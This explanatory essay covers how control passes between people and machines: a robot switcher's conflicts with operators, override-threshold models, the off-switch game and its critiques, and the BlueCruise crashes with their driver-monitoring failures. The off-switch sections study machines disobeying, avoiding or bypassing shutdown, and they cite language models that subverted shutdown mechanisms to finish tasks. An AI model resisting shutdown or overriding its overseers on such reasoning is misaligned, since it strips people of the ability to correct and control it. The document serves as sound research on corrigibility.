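### Fighting over the controls

The researchers narrowed the entrance to one office with a box that was not on the robot's map. Operators who drove slowly past it fell behind the planner's ideal speed, and the software took control from them. It also took control from operators who drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or to get better light on it. The software treated both as poor driving, although the operators had seen an obstacle that the planner didn't know about or had changed their goal. The operators then took control back to finish what they were doing.

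Control switched between operator and software 15.1 times per trial, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch it. The software started 3.4 of those transfers, so operators made about 2.6 more than they did when only they could switch, which fits Chiou and colleagues' account of people repeatedly taking control back. Trials in which the software intervened more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The interventions may have slowed people down, or slower people may have triggered more of them. The software had to wait a couple of seconds between transfers, but this was too short to prevent the conflicts over control.

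A box in a doorway differs importantly from the imagined hole in the floor. The switcher uses only smoothed forward speed, so a quick swerve at normal speed would hardly register. It reacts to slow, careful avoidance, which is how a sensible operator would drive near a serious hazard. The rule about reversing doesn't help an operator who is edging forwards.

The damage stayed small because the operator could take control back with a button, and because an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced every transfer. Collisions averaged 0.08 per trial whether or not the software could switch control. The conflict wasted time and frustrated the operator on a slow indoor robot, but the same brief confusion would matter more at higher speed or near a drop.

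Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should try to predict where the operator wants to go, explain why it transfers control, and negotiate instead of overriding. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could then refuse to hand over control. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* describes a later switcher that also uses information about the operator's state and intent, and ranks its reasons for switching by how critical they are. The researchers compared it with the 2021 switcher in a simulated disaster.

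The Birmingham laboratory has also measured trust in the original switcher, but did not use the measurements to control anything. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people drive a simulated robot through the same task five times. Half used the mixed-initiative switcher, and their average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their self-confidence rose from 3.75 to 4.5. Neither changed significantly in the other group, where only the operator could switch.

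Trust this close to the top of the scale would be of little use to a control rule, because nearly every operator would get the same value. Trust also did not correlate significantly with the share of time people let the robot drive itself, although groups of ten are too small to rule out a correlation. Operators' sense that they and the robot understood each other was more informative. In the mixed-initiative group, people who felt this more strongly started fewer transfers and finished faster. The researchers say that developing trust models good enough to guide the switching is a major challenge.

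### A threshold for overriding

The Birmingham software did not account for whether its operator would accept a transfer. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes the person's likely behaviour in the decision. Its system, Flip-Team, treats the person and the machine as a team that shares one total cost. The machine can take control from the person only if both agree, but the person may override the machine without its consent.

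Let p be the probability that the person actually overrides when doing so would help and the machine hasn't offered control. Banik and Hovakimyan call this the override propensity. A takeover by the person costs h, which includes the effort of switching attention, and a request by the machine to hand over costs a. (This h is a cost and has nothing to do with the h in the blending example.) Let D be the amount by which future costs are higher if the machine stays in control. Taking the future cost under human control as zero, the machine's team has three options:

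| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | D |
| The person tries to override | h + (1 − p) × D |
| Both agree to a handover | h + a |

An override is better than leaving the machine in control when D is greater than h/p. It is better than an agreed handover when D is less than a/(1 − p), because for larger values the risk that the override never happens costs more than the request. Both conditions can hold only if

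p ≥ h / (h + a)

With the values in Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the team should rely on an override when D is between 0.43 and 0.67 and arrange a handover when D is above 0.67. If p is 0.3, an override is never the best option, so the machine should keep control until D exceeds 0.5 and then ask the person to take over.

The machine uses the threshold to determine whether it can rely on the person to step in unprompted. How well the person would do afterwards enters the calculation separately, through D, because an operator's readiness to override may not match how well they drive. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that trust, workload and the importance of the task all influence p, and that the model doesn't separate their effects.

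They tested Flip-Team on a simulated drone descending to a set height over three seconds. The "human" was a second program that corrected the height faster but with more effort, and p changed between 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 during the descent. Over 1,000 runs, the average costs were:

| Strategy | Cost | Transfers | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the "human" | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
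| Always the machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Switching control based on the size of the error, much as the Birmingham software does, was worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary transfers, but this strategy made only half as many transfers as Flip-Team. The timing is a likelier cause. Their model penalizes a transfer more the further the drone is from its target, so waiting for a large error means switching when the penalty is high. That may be realistic, since taking over is harder in an emergency than in calm conditions, but the size of the penalty is the researchers' assumption.

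Flip-Team's advantage of 6% over constant "human" control is also a best case, because the controller knew p exactly. A real system would have to estimate it. One method that Banik and Hovakimyan propose updates the estimate at every step:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person has just overridden, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0.9 and a starting value of 0.7, two steps without an override reduce the estimate to 0.57, below the threshold of 0.6. After ten steps, which is one second in the drone simulation, it is 0.24. An attentive operator who leaves the machine alone because it is working well would therefore soon look like one who has stopped watching. The robot arm that inferred trust from interventions had the same problem.

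If the estimate is too low, Banik and Hovakimyan advise alerting the operator, which would mostly be a nuisance to someone already paying attention. If the estimate stays high, they suggest that the person may be intervening too much and that designers could build more trust in the machine. That would be the wrong remedy for an operator who keeps steering around hazards the robot cannot see, because with more trust the operator would make fewer of the overrides that keep the robot safe.

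Flip-Team would at least let that operator finish the manoeuvre, because the machine cannot take control without the operator's consent. The Birmingham switcher can do so, and its designers point out that this is useful when the operator has lost the connection or has suddenly become unable to drive. In those cases consent may never come, so a design that gives the person the final say still needs a way to detect whether the operator can respond.

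## When a machine should defer to a person who makes mistakes

Flip-Team's operators have a veto because the designers built one in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine without such a rule would still let a person overrule it. The answer depends on how sure the machine is that its plan is good and how often it expects the person to misjudge the plan. The second estimate is a form of the machine's trust in the person.

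### The off-switch game

A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each value that U could take. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

| Machine's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
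| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | U | 0 |

Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch.

A rational person allows the action if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the machine off. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. When U is negative, waiting avoids a loss that acting would cause. When U is positive, waiting secures a gain that switching off would forgo. Since waiting is at least as good for every value of U, it is at least as good on average:

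E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the machine's probabilities. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives any probability to both a positive and a negative U. This is true however confident the machine is, although the benefit shrinks as its confidence grows.

The proof holds only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the shutdown would carry no information about the action, and the machine would do better to protect the switch.

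### A person who is sometimes wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that the person misjudges it with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting is worth

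0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

so the machine should wait only if e is below 0.3, which is the chance that acting at once would be a mistake. This is the general rule for passing control, with no cost for the transfer.

The machine has to estimate e, and it can be wrong in either direction:

| Real e | Estimated e | Machine's choice | Value obtained | Value of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
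| 0.1 | 0.4 | Act | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Wait | 2 | 4 |

Each mistake loses 2 points, but underestimating the person may last longer. A machine that waits observes the person's decisions and can compare some of them with what happens next. A machine that acts at once gets no such evidence, so its low estimate of the person's ability can persist, much as underconfident plant operators never saw how well they could run the plant by hand.

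Higher stakes don't always favour asking. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, acting would be worth −23, so switching off would be the best alternative to waiting. Waiting would be worth 7 − 37e, which is better than switching off only if e is below 0.19. If the person errs more often than that, the machine should switch off without asking.

People may also be better at recognising good actions than bad ones, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows a separate error rate for each. In the original example, someone who approves everything is always right about good actions and always wrong about bad ones. Waiting for this person is worth 7 − 3 = 4, the same as not asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) likewise reduces its version of the game to two uncertainties, whether the person prefers the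 action and whether they will choose rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where this e is the mathematical constant and a larger β means more random choices. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

benefit of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

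The slope measures how much the person's probability of allowing the action increases as U rises. A correction is a decision by the person that reverses what the machine would have done alone. Uncertainty about U gives the machine more reason to wait for the person's decision, provided that the person's choices follow U closely enough.

In the simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

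### When disobeying does better

Over many decisions, a machine can learn what a person prefers and notice orders that don't fit that preference. Suppose someone always wants tea but presses the coffee button by mistake one time in five. A machine that always obeys serves the right drink 80% of the time. A machine that follows the majority of the last three orders is right about 90% of the time, and if it used many more orders, it would almost never be wrong.

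*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses the general case. In each round the person orders an action, and the machine either carries it out or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as the length and energy use of a route. The person knows the weights, and the machine infers them from the orders.

Milli and colleagues proved that, if its model is correct, the best such machine does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. With an imperfect person, the machine eventually obeys only the orders that are best for that person, so a designer who requires full obedience gives up some value.

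The researchers simulated this with ten actions, ten features and randomly drawn weights. Their machine chose the weights under which the orders so far were most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It earned more than an obedient machine, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible as it became less obedient. When the person made more mistakes, the eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to reach because the person's orders were poorer evidence of their preferences.

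### Preferences that the machine leaves out

Now suppose the tea drinker makes no mistakes but wants coffee after lunch, when they place a fifth of their orders. The record again shows 80% tea and 20% coffee, but an obedient machine is now always right. A machine that doesn't represent the time of day treats the coffee orders as mistakes, serves tea every time and is wrong a fifth of the time. The robot that treated a swerve around an unseen hole as bad driving made the same error.

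Milli and colleagues tested this by giving the machine too few or too many features. A machine with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could perform worse than one that always obeyed. A machine with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the exact model, but it still outperformed the one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

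A wrong estimate of how error-prone the person is did not worsen the maximum-likelihood machine's performance, because the error multiplies all the inferred weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The same error can harm the machine that would be best with a perfect model. That machine weighs the person's orders against its prior, the probabilities it started with, and its estimate of the person's error rate determines how much each order counts.

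Early orders can reveal that a machine's model of human preferences is missing a feature. With only one order to explain, a maximum-likelihood machine can usually find weights that make that order the best choice, so it should obey. If it often can't find such weights, a feature is probably missing. Suppose a robot can take a short, a medium or a long corridor, and its model of preferences includes only length. The operator orders the medium one because it has the driest floor. A weight on length can favor only the short corridor or the long one, so no weight makes the medium corridor the best of the three.

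The researchers turned this into a test. The machine obeys all of the first ten orders and works out, for each, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one. If it would have obeyed well under 100% of them, it keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own inferences. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

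The test would not help the tea drinker, since a simple preference for coffee explains any single coffee order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another case in which the test fails. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.) Carey imagines a machine that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both under one name. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the machine would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

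### A faulty machine with an off switch

Carey mainly objects that these results assume the machine's goals and prior are free of serious errors, whereas people need an off switch most when something in the machine has gone wrong. In one of Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct. One machine in ten has a sign error in its goals, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome then occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the successes can make up.

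Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty machine decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code shutdown, the person can order the safe action and switch off any machine that starts on the risky one. This policy earns 1 point with each of the nine machines in ten that are sound and 0 with the faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

A machine may still avoid situations in which the shutdown switch works. Carey tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward made even machines that worked properly shut themselves down. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned left it indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a tiny gain from avoiding the switch was enough to make it do so. Carey concludes that designers should put shutdown in a small module whose code they can verify, and make sure that the rest of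 the machine has no incentive to bypass it.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sums up the dispute as whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. The answer depends on the machine's model, and a machine with a bad model may have no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the action in the first worked example is good with probability 0.4, but the machine's prior is still 0.7, and the person errs 35% of the time. The machine acts at once and loses 2 points on average. With the right prior, it would have waited and gained 0.5 points on average.

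### Confidence and the end of deference

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a confident machine stop asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one booking in ten that the user would dislike. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, whether through mishearing, lying or self-deception, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

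Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior should not defer to unreliable answers. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also argues that even rare failures to defer would matter, because a single one could do irreversible harm, and that people misstate their preferences too often for anyone to assume that such failures are very unlikely.

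Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. Under the usual assumptions about rational choice, a machine loses nothing by listening to the answer if it can still choose its own action. But those assumptions may fail too. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly, can sometimes have reason to refuse even free information.

A machine can also become confident by learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, describes a machine that knows one of three goals is right, but not which one, and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers approach the off switch, it infers that the first goal is wrong. It might then shut down and leave the work to people who know the right goal, but it could do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and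 pursuing that goal itself. In the worked example, a machine that could learn U without asking would earn 7 points on average, whereas waiting earns 7 only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U.

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection as a challenge from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. Defenders can reply that a machine that has really learned what people want does no harm by refusing to shut down. That is true if its prior allowed for people's actual preferences and it learned from the evidence correctly. If not, it may become certain of the wrong goal, so designers still have to specify how the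 machine should learn, even if it starts out uncertain.

To defer to a person who makes mistakes, a machine must still have some uncertainty about that person's preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's preferences from 30 error-prone comparisons. The machine sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that represented its uncertainty, but never when it kept only its single best estimate, as a standard neural network does. The proof that uncertainty is necessary assumes that the person and the machine share the same prior, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. They also show that if communication carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

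### When each side knows something the other does not

A rational person can still choose wrongly for lack of information. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a machine has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

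| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which averages 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The machine therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2.

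Garber and colleagues proved that when one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make all the decisions. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information never lowers the best achievable score but can make the machine defer less often. Improving an operator's display to keep the operator in charge could therefore have the opposite effect. *Human Control* (2023) gives a related proof that a machine of this type shuts down when it should, but the proof requires, among other conditions, that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly.

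*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds uncertainty about how the person will interpret a request. A warehouse robot detects a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Grasping the top item would topple the stack and lose 840 points. On a sound shelf, the same grasp would gain 430. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so they would expect the grasp to gain 49 points on average and would approve it. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

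If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request would be a warning. The operator would stop the grasp, and the team would lose 100 points instead of 840. Tong shows that the operator's beliefs can move in this direction over repeated rounds, either by seeing the outcomes or by learning what requests mean. In the earlier example, e would then depend partly on how the machine asks. A robot that treats e as a fixed property of the operator may stop deferring to someone who needed only an explanation.

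The way a machine collects preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no option to call the answers incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people forced to choose can appear irrational, because they may choose at random and later reverse themselves. The machine then has less reason to defer to them. The paper's remedy is to let people leave options unranked.

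For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priority in which no gain on the task can outweigh an instruction to stop. A machine following this rule would stop regardless of how often the person makes mistakes, so it would also obey mistaken shutdown instructions. Getting a trained model to follow the rule is a separate problem. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence over the user's instructions.

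## The Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

In the off-switch game, the person always considers the machine's proposal before deciding, but the driver of a partly automated car may have stopped looking at the road. The car therefore needs a way to check whether the driver is watching. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed while their monitoring software rated both drivers as attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

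Both cars were running BlueCruise, a partial automation system that steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. On motorways that Ford has approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph.

### Two crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, the first Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone when it approached a Honda stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes intoxication. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without slowing, and the Honda's driver died.

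Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, the second Ford drove through roadworks in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota. The crash killed the drivers of both stationary cars, one of whom was standing on the road while the other was getting out. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and the NTSB estimates a blood alcohol level of roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit.

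Neither driver braked or steered before impact, and neither car did so to avoid it. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. The three people who died were all outside the Fords and had not chosen to rely on the automation.

### How the car judged its driver

BlueCruise relies on the driver to notice what the car has missed and take over without being asked. Its driver monitoring system is meant to ensure that the driver is able to do so. It works as follows:

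1. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
2. A timer runs while the gaze is in any other zone. After 5 seconds without a break, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the warning appears there first and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
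3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
4. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane markings.
5. The timer goes back to zero whenever the software detects a gaze at the windscreen, even in a single observation lasting 0.2 seconds.

This rule estimates the driver's attention, not how far the driver trusts the car. It therefore serves as the machine's trust in the human. As long as the software rates the driver as attentive, the car keeps steering and relies on the driver to catch its errors. Unlike the Michigan trust filter, the rule treats looking away from the road as a bad sign. But it still infers attention from gaze and readiness from attention, and either inference can be wrong.

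The timer resets too easily, although it does need to reset. Good drivers look at their mirrors and instruments all the time, and a system that counted every glance as inattention would be very annoying to use.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

The monitoring system saved its data from the 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash. The driver was following directions on the center console screen to a charging station. The table applies Ford's rule to the recorded glances and compares the rule's timer with a running total of the time the driver spent looking away.

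| Gaze | Duration | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Console | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Console | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, during which the car covered about 134 metres. During these glances the timer never got past 1.6 seconds, a third of the way to an alert. The software rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. No single glance at the console was unusual, and all were shorter than the 2-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends for a glance at a device in the car.

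Under this rule, even a driver who looked away for 4.8 seconds, glanced up for 0.2 seconds and repeated this for an hour would never get an alert, despite having their eyes off the road 96% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, they would travel 160 metres between glances.

A fifth of a second is not enough to regain awareness of the road. NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car on an empty motorway is just as unexpected but appears less suddenly. Drivers can tell it is stopped mainly by seeing it grow larger, which takes time.

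Looking away also slows drivers' responses after they look back at the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by NTSB, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. Ford's timer resets as soon as the driver looks back, although readiness returns gradually.

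NTSB attributes the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. The driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise. NTSB's conclusion about reliance is reasonable, but it is less informative about trust. Investigators never interviewed the driver, who told Ford's staff that they were "definitely paying attention to the road". People also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. The automation probably contributed, though, because several road studies that NTSB cites found that drivers look away for longer when partial automation is on.

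### Adding up the glances

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, gives points for a monitoring system that also catches repeated short glances. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a short distraction as glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The episode ends only when the driver looks at the road for long enough to take in the situation fully, which NTSB gives as 2 seconds. The two rules compare as follows:

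- **Ford:** alert when the present glance away reaches 5 seconds. A 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer.
- **Euro NCAP:** alert when all glances away in the last 30 seconds add up to 10. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the total.

A driver who kept up the San Antonio pattern of looking away from the road 80% of the time would trigger Euro NCAP's rule after about 12.5 seconds but would never trigger Ford's.

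It is harder to say whether the European rule would have made a difference in the actual crash. The last 5 seconds add only 4 seconds of looking away to the total, so the answer depends on where the driver was looking before then. Data that the car had sent to Ford show two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Each came after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. NTSB adds these periods to the final 4 seconds and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the glance that led to the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash, so most of it falls outside the last 30 seconds. The glances before the alerts and at the end account for only 10 to 13 of those 30 seconds, though the true figure may be higher.

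If the driver never looked at the road for 2 seconds at a time between the two alerts, the European total would have reached 10 no later than 8 seconds before the crash, when Ford's rule gave its second alert. If the driver did look up for that long, the total would have restarted from zero and might not have reached 10 in time. The rules differ more clearly on what counts as recovery, because glances of 0.4 seconds would not have made the driver attentive again under the European rule.

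An extra alert might not have helped. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was already in view and still about 270 metres ahead of the Ford. The driver must have looked up, because the alerts stopped, but was soon looking at the console again.

Euro NCAP also treats a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds as a distraction. Under that rule, the San Antonio alerts would have come a second or two earlier. It also awards points if the car responds to distraction by making its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive. The car's estimate of the driver's attention then changes how the car itself behaves, which is useful when a driver ignores warnings.

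Stricter rules bring more needless alerts. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) warns that some systems cannot reliably tell driving-related glances from others, because the places drivers look are often close together. These systems have to apply the same 3-second limit to both, so their drivers get more alerts for things like checking a mirror. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring technology, so it has an interest in making accuracy sound important, but the problem is real. Drivers who get alerts for driving properly may learn to ignore them.

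### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds before the crash and rated the driver as attentive with high confidence. A rule that added up glances away from the road would have counted none in those seconds, because the error was in the gaze measurement.

The system's camera saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before the crash. It shows the driver sitting upright with both eyes open, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge that is barely in the frame. Investigators suspected the object was a phone resting on top of the steering wheel, and they tested this at a Ford site in Michigan in November 2024. They adjusted the seat and steering column of an identical car until the camera's view matched the picture, then had a volunteer hold a phone in the same place and look at a series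 of targets.

| Where the volunteer looked | Zone recorded by the system |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways | Windscreen |
| Dashboard just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |

The system was good at telling whether the driver was looking at the windscreen or at the dashboard just below it. However, it recorded only the direction of the gaze, and a phone half a metre away can lie in the same direction as a lorry 100 metres ahead. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

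The test proves that a driver could read a phone in this position without getting an alert, but not that this driver was doing so. The test volunteer was 3 inches taller than the driver, and investigators never obtained the phone. Its records show no call or text message at the moment of the crash, though they would not show the use of most apps. The NTSB calls phone use likely and lists alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, as another cause. A drunk driver could also fail to react while looking at the road.

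The car could not detect that either. Ford's monitoring camera checks only for distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford system infers drowsiness from unsteady steering, but it doesn't work when BlueCruise is on because the driver isn't steering.

Euro NCAP tests for phone use, including phones held at the upper left or right of the steering wheel. But its test for phones held up in front of the windscreen excludes the central part of the driver's view. A car might therefore earn full marks even if it rates a driver holding a phone straight ahead as attentive.

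### Why the cars did not brake

The monitoring system matters most when the car is likely to fail, and both Fords were in a situation that their designers knew to be difficult. BlueCruise leaves the speed to adaptive cruise control, which slows down for traffic ahead. Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). This rule applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so it covers a car that was already stopped when it came into range but not one that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule.

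Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cut-off. It brakes only when the camera and radar together give the highest of six levels of confidence that there is something to brake for. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle with the lowest level of confidence, 0.4 seconds before the impact. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed at night.

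The drivers were therefore relying on the car to handle the road, while the car's design relied on them to handle stationary vehicles. If the car has almost no chance of dealing with an obstacle, the risk of a crash is the risk that the driver misses it. With the invented figures used earlier for the decision rule, that is 3% for an attentive driver and 30% for a distracted one. A system that can detect when it is in a situation it handles badly could require more attention from the driver, for example by shortening the time before an alert. BlueCruise did not do this in the Philadelphia roadworks.

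Ford adopted the 65 mph rule to limit false alarms. Faster cars have to react at longer range, where the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle. A car that brakes unnecessarily on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

Some invented numbers show that this is a serious problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the stationary objects detected at long range is a vehicle in the car's path. The software recognises 95% of those vehicles and mistakes 1% of the other objects for vehicles. The chance that a detected "vehicle" is real is then

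(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.087

so about 91% of the braking would be for nothing. Even so, braking would be the better choice if a missed vehicle cost more than about 10.5 times as much as a needless slowdown. Hitting a stopped car at 75 mph is surely worse than that if the needless slowdown is gentle, though perhaps not if it is an emergency stop in dense traffic. NTSB gives no real figures for how often Ford's sensors make this mistake, so nobody can settle the matter from its report.

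Ford's argument is also weaker than it looks because braking and doing nothing are not the only options. The car could warn the driver, and as Inagaki and Sheridan pointed out, a needless warning does less harm than needless braking. Ford could also have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph, which would have kept the cruise control below the speeds at which it ignores stationary vehicles. Ignoring them is defensible only if the driver is watching the road, and a 0.2-second glance is not enough to establish that.

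In May 2024, NHTSA issued an automatic braking standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029. Day and night, they will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at up to 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, close to the speed in the San Antonio crash, would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it began to brake 146 feet (45 metres) away. In the crash data that NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

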